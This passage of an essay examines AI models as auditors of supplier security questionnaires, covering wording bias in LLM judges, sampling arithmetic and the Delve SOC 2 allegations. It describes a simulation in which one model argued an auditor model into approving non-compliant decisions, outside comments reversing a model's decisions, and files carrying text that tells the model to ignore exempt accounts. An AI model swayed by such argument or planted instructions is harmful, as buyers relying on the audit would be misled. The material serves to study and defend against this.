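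Close cases produce most of the noise. All of Gemini's changes came from 10 of the 50 test items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability, an option or a score instead of text. Over five runs on one set of items, 2.9% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all on items where its average probability of "yes" was between 40% and 60%. A buyer that tests only easy cases will measure little noise and few flips, so the test cases should include about as many close calls as real suppliers' answers do.

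### Calculating the flip rate and its direction

Suppose a buyer tests 100 pairs and the verdict changes in 20 of them. The flip rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. A pass and a fail on the same facts can't both be right, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong.

The buyer should then count the flips in each direction. Suppose that in 17 of the 20 the favourable answer passed and the plain one failed, and that in the other 3 the plain answer passed and the favourable one failed. If favourable wording gave no advantage, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would be

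p = 2 × [C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.003

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 flips, and the 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the opposite direction. This calculation is called a sign test. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 400 tests, so this AI auditor almost certainly favours flattering wording. If the split had been 12 to 8, the flip rate would still have been 20%, but p would have been about 0.5 and the flips could easily have been noise.

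The reruns show roughly how many flips the wording caused. Suppose 6 of the 100 plain answers got a different verdict on the second run. Random changes are equally likely to help or hurt the supplier, so on average three would go each way. Noise could therefore account for all 3 of the flips against favourable wording and about 3 of the 17 in its favour, which leaves about 14. A supplier similar to the test cases could raise its chance of passing by about 14 percentage points by improving only the wording of its answers.

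These calculations treat the pairs as independent. Ten pairs about each of ten companies contain less information than one pair about each of a hundred, because answers from the same company tend to have the same strengths and gaps. No flips in 100 independent pairs would be a good result, but the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Adding pairs in which the facts differ

An AI auditor that fails every supplier has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate doesn't show that an auditor can judge substance. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both whether a model ignored differences in style and whether it noticed differences in substance. They had a language model rewrite 600 research ideas in several styles and write versions with more substance, less substance or flawed logic.

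When one version of an idea was better than the other, the judging model scored it higher only 50% of the time. When the better version was worded plainly and the worse one persuasively, the model scored the better one higher 55% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the model wasn't necessarily guessing, but it often couldn't tell a good idea from a hollow one.

A buyer can add similar pairs to its own test. In one, both answers could be plain, but only one of the two suppliers reviews contractors' accounts, so the verdict or score should differ. In another, the weaker supplier could have the more flattering answer, and the stronger supplier should still do better.

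The buyer should look at the scores in these pairs as well as the written explanations. *PaperAnchor* (2026) altered five numbers in each of 60 research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten of the AI-written reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Yet two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 3.8 to 4.8 points out of 100, and Claude Haiku and Sonnet lowered their scores for the altered papers by less than that. An AI auditor's explanation can likewise repeat a crucial figure that barely affected the score.

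### Confident and cautious research papers

Peer review resembles a supplier audit in that researchers describe their own work and want a favourable verdict. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers from a major AI conference, which had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. Any rating above 4.5 counted as acceptance.

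| Model | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 23.8% |
| GLM4.7 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma3 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Claude and Gemini had similar flip rates, but Claude's flips favoured the confident version by more than seven to one and Gemini's by only three to two. Much of Gemini's flipping was probably noise. It also flipped on 22% of papers in a separate comparison between versions that imitated native and non-native writers of English, and those flips were split almost evenly between the two versions.

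Gemma3's verdicts almost never flipped, but the wording did affect its ratings. It rated the confident version higher for 52% of the papers and the cautious one higher for only 9%. Its average ratings, 7.2 and 6.7, were so far above the acceptance threshold of 4.5 that the difference rarely affected the verdict. With a threshold of 7, it could have flipped much more often. Buyers should therefore record the average change in score as well as the flip rate, particularly if they might change the threshold later.

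The models mainly penalised caution. All six rated the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. When the researchers added hedges such as "may" and "appears" to the confident versions, all three models in that test lowered their ratings. Removing emphatic words had less effect. An AI auditor with the same tendency would hurt a careful engineer who writes "as far as we know" more than it would help a salesperson who writes "world-class".

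One objection is that someone who writes that a result "appears" to hold may have doubts that a reviewer should consider. An automatic check of factual consistency with the original gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. After the researchers removed hedging and emphatic expressions, the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935. Some of the lower ratings may therefore have been a reasonable response to weaker claims, although the researchers had told the rewriting model to keep each claim's strength the same.

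Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording, but it also agreed with human reviewers the most closely of the models. Its agreement score was 0.882, compared with 0.835 between human reviewers. A buyer that only compares its AI auditor's scores with experts' scores could therefore miss a large framing effect.

#### Layout and formatting

Chen and Xiao's résumé test produced higher flip rates, from 28.5% to 45.6%, but these rates are harder to apply to audits. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers compared applicants in pairs and also counted a change from a tie to a preference as a flip.

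For the only model analysed by type of change, imitating the garbled layout that often results from converting documents changed 47% of decisions, while polishing the prose with AI changed 40%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five models chose the version with headings, bullet points and similar formatting in 73% to 97% of comparisons, while people chose it in 57%. A buyer that accepts both PDFs and web forms should include both in its test.

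### Framing the question instead of the answer

Much of the research on framing changes the wording of a question while keeping the evidence the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, asked eight models about medical treatments in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". For both questions in each of the 6,614 pairs, the models received the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then classified the conclusion of each answer.

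The two conclusions agreed in 72.0% of cases when the questions were framed in opposite ways, and in 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Opposite framing therefore added only about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the roughly 24 produced by noise. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and it grew to almost 8 points in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns.

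In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine and finance. In one case, someone wanted to bring a small claim against a chain whose local branch had closed. A neutral question asked which of four categories applied, while others suggested either the correct category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question suggested the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one.

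Kim and colleagues also calculated how often a model answered every version of a case's questions correctly. The rate ranged from 1.4% to 35.2% for multiple-choice questions and was zero for every model on yes/no questions. This measure is very strict because each case had about 60 yes/no versions. A model that answered each version correctly 99% of the time, with random errors, would get all 60 right for only 55% of cases. But the tested models answered only 52% to 61% of individual yes/no questions correctly, which is little better than guessing.

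The researchers also gave reworded instructions to a simulated household robot. On average, it completed 56% of the task with neutral instructions, 55% when the wording pointed it in the right direction, and 52% when the wording was misleading, so the effect on the average was small.

These results may overstate how sensitive the best current models are to wording. The largest of the nine models that answered the text questions had 70 billion parameters, and larger models within each family were generally more consistent when the question suggested a wrong answer. All nine also had to answer without reasoning first.

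Neither study shows how much a supplier could gain by rewording its answers. In both studies, the person asking the question chose the framing, whereas in an audit the buyer writes the question and the supplier writes the answer. The studies do show that a model can reach different conclusions from the same documents, so a buyer can't assume that attached evidence will correct for a supplier's flattering wording.

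An AI auditor could reach contradictory verdicts on the same supplier's answer depending on whether the buyer's prompt asks "Does this supplier meet the requirement?" or "Does this supplier fall short of the requirement?" A buyer can ask both questions and have a person review the supplier if the verdicts disagree.

One part of Kim and colleagues' test is closer to a supplier's slanted answer. They kept the multiple-choice question neutral but attached a reason that pointed towards a wrong option. The models still answered correctly 67% to 85% of the time, more often than with the neutral question alone. The added reasons may therefore have contained useful information as well as misleading emphasis, so the result does not establish that models resist slanted evidence.

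### When the audited party can respond

A supplier has the best opportunity to influence an AI auditor after the first verdict, when it knows the auditor's objection. Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, simulated this situation in 2026 with 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about AI models. In each case, one language model defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. Another model audited the decision and gave a first verdict. In most set-ups, the first model could then respond before the auditor gave a final verdict.

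In one case, the first model proposed certifying an AI system that had met its overall performance target but did worse for small businesses. The policy didn't allow such a weakness unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved plan to address it. When the auditor objected, the first model conceded that the evidence was incomplete but argued that the company could certify the system with a disclosure and deal with the weakness in later tests.

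Responses like this one contained no new evidence, but they changed the auditor's verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats, in 12% of cases. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence. The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the first model could not respond.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 25 cases. If the true approval rate had been 12% there too, the auditor would still have approved none of the 25 about 4% of the time. Every decision in the simulation lacked sufficient evidence, so it can't show how often a response would correct an unfair verdict. The auditor also had no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, so the result concerns persuasion, not payment.

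Krishnan suggests that an auditor should change a verdict to compliant only if the audited party supplies the missing evidence, or if the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and explains why. Krishnan admits that this rule is very strict, since a better explanation of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to that concern. In that study, language models argued legal cases before other models acting as judges, and the judges showed signs of responding to the legal substance of the arguments as well as to rhetoric.

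#### Asking again without the comments

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) found that outside comments that added no facts reversed about a third of Jev's correct decisions. The paper's defence tracks who wrote each piece of text. The software gets one decision with everything included, then another with only the original record and any updates from trusted sources. If the decisions differ because of the outside comments, it keeps the one made without them. Because untrusted comments can't affect the decision the software keeps, the defence blocked every attack the researchers tested it on. It takes at most one extra query.

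The defence depends on a record that the interested party did not write, but in a questionnaire audit the supplier's answers are the record. If the buyer treats them as trusted, the AI auditor sees their flattering wording both times, so its two decisions match and the defence has no effect. If the buyer treats them as outside comments and removes them, the AI auditor has nothing left to judge.

At the appeal stage, the buyer can keep the supplier's reply separate from its original answers and change the first verdict only if the reply contains a new record, such as a log or a test report. This would prevent the supplier from getting a pass through argument alone, but it wouldn't remove any slant from the original answers.

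### Reducing the effect of wording

#### Scoring facts instead of prose

The buyer can divide the work into two steps. First, a model extracts facts from the answer, such as the share of accounts the supplier reviews, how often it reviews them and when it last did so. The model enters "not stated" for any fact the answer leaves out. Second, a fixed rule turns these entries into a score. Both answers in the access-review pair give 85%, twice a year and March, so they would get the same score.

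Chen and Xiao included a program that worked much like this. It looked for set phrases about skills and tasks and added years of experience. Its flip rate was zero, but the researchers had kept those phrases the same in every version, which guaranteed that result. With real answers, a model has to do the extraction, and wording can affect that step too. For example, the model might record that a supplier reviews all accounts because the answer mentions a "comprehensive" programme.

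The buyer can find such errors by running the test pairs through the extraction step alone and comparing the fields. Muth and Margraf's agents were better at extracting information than at judging compliance, which is some reason for optimism. The main drawback is that a fixed rule ignores anything the form has no field for. A supplier with an unusual but effective control could fail unfairly, so suppliers need a way to request human review.

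#### Rewriting answers or warning the model

Another model could rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the AI auditor scores it. *Judging the Judges* recommends either standardising the formatting or telling the judging model to ignore it. Standardising the wording is riskier, because the rewriting model has to decide whether "generally" is a cautious habit or an admission of exceptions. If it deletes an exception, the AI auditor will score the answer without it. Rewriting also can't restore information the supplier left out, such as any mention of contractors.

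Ji and colleagues left the text unchanged and trained a separate model to identify its style and warn the judge not to reward it. Their measure of how much style affected the scores fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, so a buyer that looked only at this measure would have seen little benefit. But the judge became much better at recognising substance. It gave the better version a higher score in 76% of comparisons, up from 50%. When the worse version had the more persuasive wording, it did so in 90%, up from 55%.

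*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) had models consider the opposite framing of a question and then revise their answers. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the difference between the two framings by an average of 92% in eight models with at most 14 billion parameters. However, "unknown" was the correct answer to every question in that test, so a model could improve its result just by declining to commit. An AI auditor that did the same would be more consistent, but it might return "insufficient evidence" for good and bad suppliers alike.

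#### Using several models

A panel of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, using the formula for correlated votes, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would likely have produced fewer than one such item.

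Voting among models is a poor way to correct for framing, because the models may lean in the same direction. All six reviewer models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested preferred confident papers, so a majority vote among them would keep most of that preference. The buyer would do better to run its own test and choose the model with the smallest slant, provided that the model also responds when the facts change.

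#### Sending borderline cases to people

Human review works well against noise because noise mostly affects close cases, which the buyer can recognise from their scores or from reruns that disagree. A slant is harder to catch this way. Suppose the pass mark is 6 out of 10 and people review every score between 5.5 and 6.5. If flattering wording adds a full point, a supplier that would have scored 5.7 with a plain answer gets 6.7 and passes without review.

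The paired test shows how wide a range of scores people should review. In this example, they should review at least every score from 6 to 7, because suppliers in that range might have failed with plainer answers. They should also review some scores just below 6, because cautious wording can lower a score. Reviewers should read the extracted facts before the supplier's prose, since confident writing can influence people too.

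## Checking answers against independent evidence

Even an AI auditor that ignores flattering wording needs independent evidence to catch false answers that are consistent with each other. Few buyers have time to gather it for every answer, so they have to decide which evidence to accept and how many answers to check.

### Ranking evidence by who controls it

Suppliers handle most of the evidence about themselves at some stage, so buyers can rank evidence by how much of it the supplier could have chosen, altered or left out.

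Suppose the supplier claims that all 200 of its staff use two-factor login, but the claim is false in two ways. The main login system exempts 20 salespeople who found the second step inconvenient, and 30 staff use an old customer database with its own login page, which requires only a password.

| Evidence | What the supplier controls | Does it reveal the 20 exemptions? | Does it reveal the old database? |
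|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Everything | No | No |
| Policy document | Everything | Only if the policy lists them | Only if the policy lists it |
| Screenshot | Which screen to show, and when | Only if they are on that screen | No |
| System export | Which system to export, and any filtering or editing | Yes, if nobody altered the file | No |
| Live query by the auditor | Which systems the auditor can reach | Yes | Only if the auditor can reach it |
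| Outside measurement | What is visible from the internet | No | Yes, if its login page is visible |
| Third-party record | Little, except sometimes whether to release it | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The supplier's statement reveals nothing by itself, but it gives the buyer a fixed claim that later evidence can contradict. A policy requiring all staff to use two-factor login shows only that the supplier has made a rule. The policy's date can also be informative, since one created the day after the questionnaire arrived probably hasn't changed anyone's habits yet.

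A screenshot of the settings page might show that two-factor login is "required" but leave out exemptions listed on another tab. Someone could also switch the setting on, take the screenshot and switch it off again. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns about a related mistake, the "test of one", in which an auditor checks a single instance and concludes that a control worked all year.

An export of all accounts would show "off" next to 20 names. If the supplier filtered the list to hide them, the export would have 180 rows for a company with 200 staff, and comparing it with the payroll would reveal the gap. But if someone changed the 20 entries to "on", the file would show no sign of the problem.

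A live query prevents that, because the auditor runs it and receives the result directly. The supplier could still remove the exemptions an hour beforehand, so the auditor should also request the login records for the past three months, which would show the salespeople logging in with only a password. But the query covers only the systems the supplier has connected. KPMG makes this point about automated compliance tools, which can confirm that encryption is on for every database they monitor but can't confirm that they monitor every database.

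To find the old database, the auditor could scan the supplier's internet addresses for login pages and try a test account on each. The scan needs the supplier's permission and wouldn't reveal the exemptions. A third-party record could reveal either problem, but such records often exist only after something has gone wrong. Travelers learned how International Control Services really used multi-factor authentication when it investigated a ransomware attack. If a search for breaches and lawsuits finds nothing, the supplier may just have been lucky.

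In this example, the live query finds only the exemptions and the outside scan finds only the database, so a buyer needs both kinds of evidence to find both problems. The table ranks evidence by how hard it is to manipulate, and evidence near the bottom can still cover less than evidence above it.

A document's place in the ranking also depends on where its author got the information. If a consultant interviews the supplier's IT manager and writes down the answers, the result looks like a third-party record but contains only the supplier's statements. KPMG advises readers of audit reports to challenge any conclusion that rests mainly on "inquiry", the auditors' term for asking people.

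### The Delve case

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's security controls are well designed and, in the Type II version, whether they worked over a period of months. The company describes its systems and controls, the accountants test the controls, and customers often accept the report instead of checking for themselves.

Delve, a start-up in San Francisco, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and had more than 500 customers at the time, according to Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*. In March 2026 an anonymous group that described itself as Delve customers accused the company of faking compliance.

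#### What the investigators alleged

In *Delve*, the group DeepDelver (2026) worked from a Delve spreadsheet that leaked in December 2025 and linked to customers' draft audit documents. The group counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them. In 493 of these reports, the same awkward sentence about security software appeared in the section where each company is supposed to describe its own systems.

Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II. DeepDelver alleged that all 259 contained the same tests with the same results. According to each of these reports, the accountants couldn't test certain controls because the company had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the period. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in each report.

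The most serious allegation was that Delve wrote the accountants' conclusions in advance. Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the final opinion while the spaces for the customer's description of its company were still blank. One customer replaced the standard description with a detailed one of its own, but its report still had the same tests and results as the others.

DeepDelver also said that Delve's software produced ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings, which customers could accept with a click. When a buyer sent one of these customers a security questionnaire, Delve's AI used the policies to answer about 70% of the questions. According to DeepDelver, the answers included false claims that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and regularly practised restoring its backups.

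If this account is accurate, the buyer could have received a questionnaire, a set of policies and an accountants' report that agreed because they came from the same templates. An AI auditor that compared the three would have found them consistent. The accountants' report would have looked like third-party evidence, but like the other two documents, it would have contained only the supplier's description of itself, and much of that description would have come from Delve.

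#### What Delve replied

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the allegations. It said that Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It said that overlap between reports is expected because companies adopt standard sets of controls and Delve uses templates that auditors provide. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing.

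Standard controls could explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls and describe the same tests. They are a weaker explanation for identical results. Suppose each company had a 98% chance of losing no customers during a three-month period. If the companies were independent, the chance that none of the 259 lost a customer would be

0.98²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. So the sentence about departing customers was probably false in at least some of the documents. That doesn't establish who wrote it, or whether the accountants corrected it before signing. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report and found no difference except a digital signature, and said the same was true of the other companies. A fairer test would take a random sample of final reports and compare them with the accountants' working papers.

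Delve's later statements were more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the company's chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows. It also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, but continued to deny that it faked evidence.

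Kaushik attributed the leak to a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, and said the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots. An attacker's motives would be a good reason to check the leaked files for tampering, but they wouldn't make an authentic report any more accurate.

#### What others have established

Analytics Drift reports that Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed on 4 April 2026 that Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator had parted ways. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but no ruling. The split and the lawsuit show that people took the allegations seriously, but neither proves them. Chio (2026) wrote on 21 May in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations "remain unproven". Chio runs a company that sells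 software for assessing vendors, so he had little commercial reason to play them down.

The American Institute of CPAs, whose standards govern SOC 2 reports, issued guidance in May 2026 for the reviewers who inspect accounting firms' work. KPMG says the guidance addresses risks in how firms perform SOC 2 audits. It concerns the whole market and makes no finding about Delve. The problem predates the Delve case. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, a member of the institute's SOC 2 working group described reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

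Delve's customers had to reassure their own customers quickly. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) stated that the company's controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". A buyer who had relied on Scape's SOC 2 report now had only Scape's word for this, though it may well be true.

#### Reading a SOC 2 report

A buyer can judge much of a SOC 2 report's quality from the report itself. KPMG recommends checking whether it covers the systems the buyer will use, and whether it explains how the accountants tested each control and what evidence they examined. A report with a few well-explained failures can be more reassuring than one that lists none. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to confirm that their auditor designed its own tests and did not receive conclusions drafted by the software platform.

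A buyer with many suppliers can also compare their reports with one another. Someone who read a single report from the leak might have noticed only clumsy grammar, but the repetition was obvious across 494. An AI auditor could compare each new report with those on file and flag any that gives the same results in the same words as an unrelated company's report.

### How many answers to check

A spot check can't confirm a whole questionnaire, but a few random checks can make widespread false answering hard to hide. If a share f of a supplier's claims is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false claim is

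1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This formula assumes that the supplier has made a very large number of claims. If there are only 100, each check removes one claim from those remaining, so the auditor needs somewhat fewer checks.

| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one, from a very large number of claims | The same, from 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
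| 10% | 29 | 25 |
| 20% | 14 | 13 |

IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten controls at random and verify that the evidence behind their own questionnaire answers exists and is current. If 10 of 100 answers are false, ten checks miss all of them 33% of the time:

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33

Five checks miss all the false claims 58% of the time. Even if ten random checks find nothing wrong, up to about a quarter of the claims could still be false.

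Small samples are much more likely to expose a supplier like MORSECORP, which on the earlier estimate made at least 80 false claims out of about 104. Three random checks would have found at least one false claim about 99% of the time. A buyer that can make only three checks per supplier should still make them, because they can catch the suppliers with the most false claims.

These figures assume that a check always recognises a false claim. If the evidence exposes only a share d of false claims, the auditor has to replace f with f × d in the formula. With 10% of claims false and evidence that exposes 70% of them, the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 42. With screenshots that expose only 20%, it rises to 149. A buyer with limited time may therefore learn more from a few live queries than from many screenshots.

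When a check finds a false answer, it makes more sense for the buyer to check more answers than to reject the supplier immediately, and to reject the supplier if the errors are frequent or one of them is serious. Rejecting every supplier with one false answer would punish ordinary mistakes. If a careful supplier gets 2% of a long questionnaire wrong by accident, 59 checks would find at least one error about 70% of the time, so most such suppliers would lose the contract.

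### Drawing the sample after the answers are in

The auditor should choose which answers to check only after the supplier has submitted all of them. If the supplier knows in advance which ten of its 100 answers the auditor will verify, it can answer those ten truthfully and give ten false answers among the other 90. An auditor who assumes the supplier couldn't predict the selection would put the chance of catching at least one of those ten false answers at 67%, when it is actually zero.

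If the auditor checks the same ten controls every year, suppliers will learn to look after those ten and can neglect the rest. The auditor can still check a few critical controls, such as backups, every year, as long as it draws the others at random. Software should make the draw with a random number generator, because a language model asked to "pick ten at random" tends to favor some choices.

The supplier might also suspect the auditor of choosing the answers most likely to fail, or of sparing a favoured client. To rule this out, they can agree beforehand to generate the sample from a number neither controls, such as a public lottery result announced after the deadline for answers. Either can then repeat the draw and get the same ten questions.

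Time usually passes between the draw and the check. A supplier that learns on Monday that the auditor will examine two-factor login on Friday can remove the 20 exemptions on Wednesday. This improves its security but hides that its answer was false, which would have been a reason to doubt its other answers. The auditor should therefore request records from before the draw. If the supplier resubmits corrected answers, the auditor needs a new sample, because the supplier had a strong reason to fix the answers the auditor had already checked.

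### Detection risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its audit rules define *detection risk* as the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters for judging whether the platform complies with an obligation. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that the rules require auditors to choose samples that minimise this risk and to justify the sample size and sampling method.

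For the questionnaire with 10 false answers among 100, the detection risk is 33% after 10 perfect checks and 5% after 25. Detection risk also includes failures unrelated to sampling, such as when an auditor checks a false answer but accepts an edited export as evidence for it.

Financial auditors often multiply detection risk by two other risks. *Inherent risk* is the chance that the problem arises in the first place, and *control risk* is the chance that the company's own procedures fail to correct it. Suppose 30% of suppliers write ten false answers in their first draft, half of those suppliers don't notice, and the buyer makes ten checks. The chance that the buyer accepts a questionnaire with ten false answers is then

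0.30 × 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 5%

With 25 checks, it is less than 1%. The buyer has little control over the first two figures, so it has to make more checks on suppliers with poor procedures.

Even a large random sample can mislead if the auditor draws it from an incomplete list. Sekwenz and colleagues discuss this problem for illegal content on platforms. A sample of posts that are online after moderation excludes posts the platform has already removed, so it can show what users still see but not how much illegal material people upload. Similarly, an auditor that draws 59 accounts from the supplier's main login system will never draw one from the old database. Before sampling, the auditor should try to confirm that the list is complete, for example by comparing it with payroll records or software invoices.

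Platforms also publish transparency reports about their own moderation, and auditors have begun to verify them. Zornetta (2026) notes that those who demand verification assume the reports could guide public policy, but only if someone can reliably check them.

### What an AI auditor can add

#### Comparing documents

An AI auditor can compare whole sets of documents as well as answers. To test the two-factor claim, it could match the names on the payroll with those in the account export, even if one list has "Liz Moore" and the other "Elizabeth Moore-Hall". It could also search the supplier's help-desk tickets for requests such as "please turn off the code for the sales team". Such comparisons may reveal little if the auditor can read only documents the supplier wrote for the audit. Tickets and invoices are more useful because employees created them for other purposes, usually before anyone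 knew there would be an audit.

#### Querying systems directly

Many compliance tools already connect to a company's cloud services and monitor hundreds of technical settings, according to KPMG. A buyer's AI auditor could use the same kind of connection. In the two-factor example, the supplier would create a temporary account that can read settings but not change them. The AI auditor would then:

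1. Count the active accounts in the login system and compare the number with the payroll.
2. List the accounts that don't require a second proof of identity.
3. Search three months of login records for password-only logins.
4. Save each query with its time and result, so that a person can repeat it.

Most of this checking is ordinary programming. A language model helps mainly when the records are messy or when someone has to decide whether an exception matters. For instance, an exempt account might belong to a printer instead of a person.

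Settings can also change during the audit period. KPMG gives the example of someone switching off the rules that stop programmers from altering important code without review, then switching them back on. A better auditor investigates whether the rules stayed on throughout the period, instead of just confirming from a checklist that they are on today. An AI auditor with access to the history of these settings could search all of it instead of a few dates.

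#### Checking every claim

If each check takes few enough resources, an AI auditor can check every claim instead of a sample. Suppose a supplier makes 100 claims and five are false. A person who checks ten at random finds 0.5 false claims on average, and misses all five 58% of the time. Suppose an AI auditor checks all 100 and flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On average it flags about nine claims, four false and five true. A person who investigates those nine does about as much work as before but finds four false claims on average instead of 0.5.

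This advantage depends on the errors being unrelated. If all five false claims concern the old database and the AI auditor has no access to it, the auditor could miss all five. The flags alone don't show how many false claims the auditor misses, so the person who follows them up should also estimate this by checking a few randomly chosen claims that the auditor accepted.

#### Evidence on how well it works

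There is little public evidence on how accurate AI auditors are when they can query a company's systems directly. The 80% and 5% above are illustrative, and a buyer would have to measure its own AI auditor's accuracy. The buyer could, for example, ask a few cooperative suppliers to exempt some test accounts from two-factor login and count how many the AI auditor finds.

A related design has had some testing outside auditing. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) describes a system built for a South Korean institution that guarantees tenants' deposits. A statistical model forecasts the share of guarantees that will fail in each region and housing type. Software then puts the forecast, the recent average, the main factors and any warnings about small samples into a fixed record. A language model writes a report from the record, and a program checks the report's numbers, units, dates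 and conclusions against the record before an analyst makes the final decision.

Kim tested eight language models on artificial cases modelled on the institution's data. With the structured record, the models reported the numbers more faithfully and made more claims supported by the evidence than with unstructured data alone. Most of the 51 practitioners who evaluated the reports found them useful and supported a trial.

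An AI auditor could use such a record to keep the facts separate from the text of its report. For the two-factor claim, the record might contain "200 accounts, 20 exempt, main login system only, queried on 3 June". If the report then stated that all staff use two-factor login, a simple program would catch the error. The report would also have to mention that other systems remain unchecked, because the record covers only the main login system. But Kim's checks compare the report with the record, so they can't detect false data in the record, such as data from an export the supplier had edited.

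### Costs, confidentiality and security

At one hour each, 59 checks against independent evidence would take 59 hours. Most practitioners in ProcessUnity's survey already spent more than 40 hours on an entire assessment. AI can reduce the buyer's share of this work, but the supplier still has to create accounts, explain its systems and discuss the exceptions.

A supplier with 500 customers can't reasonably be audited 500 times. Usually one auditor does the work and every customer reads the same report, which is why SOC 2 reports exist. This is much cheaper, but a false pass misleads all 500 customers at once. The supplier also normally chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Customers could instead choose an auditor themselves and share the cost, although each would be tempted to let the others pay.

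An unusually low price can be a warning sign. DeepDelver reported that Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report and eventually agreed to $6,000 for the report, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and there would have been no money to pay the accountants.

Suppliers also object that their systems contain confidential information. Login records show when and where each employee works, and help-desk tickets can contain customers' personal data. One reply is that the auditor often needs only totals. An auditor can disprove the two-factor claim by learning that 20 of 200 accounts are exempt, without seeing any names. Similarly, in Kim's design, the raw guarantee records stay inside the institution and the language model receives only summaries.

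If the supplier calculates the totals itself, the auditor still relies on the supplier's figures. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing the query, watching it run on the supplier's system and asking to see a few randomly chosen rows on screen. The supplier keeps its data, and the auditor can still notice if the totals don't match the rows. The AI auditor could also run on the supplier's premises, if the auditor can verify that nobody has changed the AI's software or instructions.

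The security objection is harder to answer. An AI auditor with access to hundreds of companies would be a valuable target, and an attacker could use its findings to see where each company is weak. The Delve leak, which exposed information about customers who had hired Delve to help them with security, shows that this concern is realistic. DeepDelver reported that the draft reports contained signatures and diagrams of customers' systems. Delve's chief executive first told customers that human error had made the document public, and later described a targeted attack.

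Temporary, read-only accounts limit the damage, especially if the supplier records every query and can cut off access at any time. But someone who steals the login can still read whatever the AI auditor could. The files may also contain text written to mislead the model, such as an instruction to ignore the exempt accounts. For the most sensitive systems, a supplier could reasonably insist that a person from the audit firm inspect the records on site.

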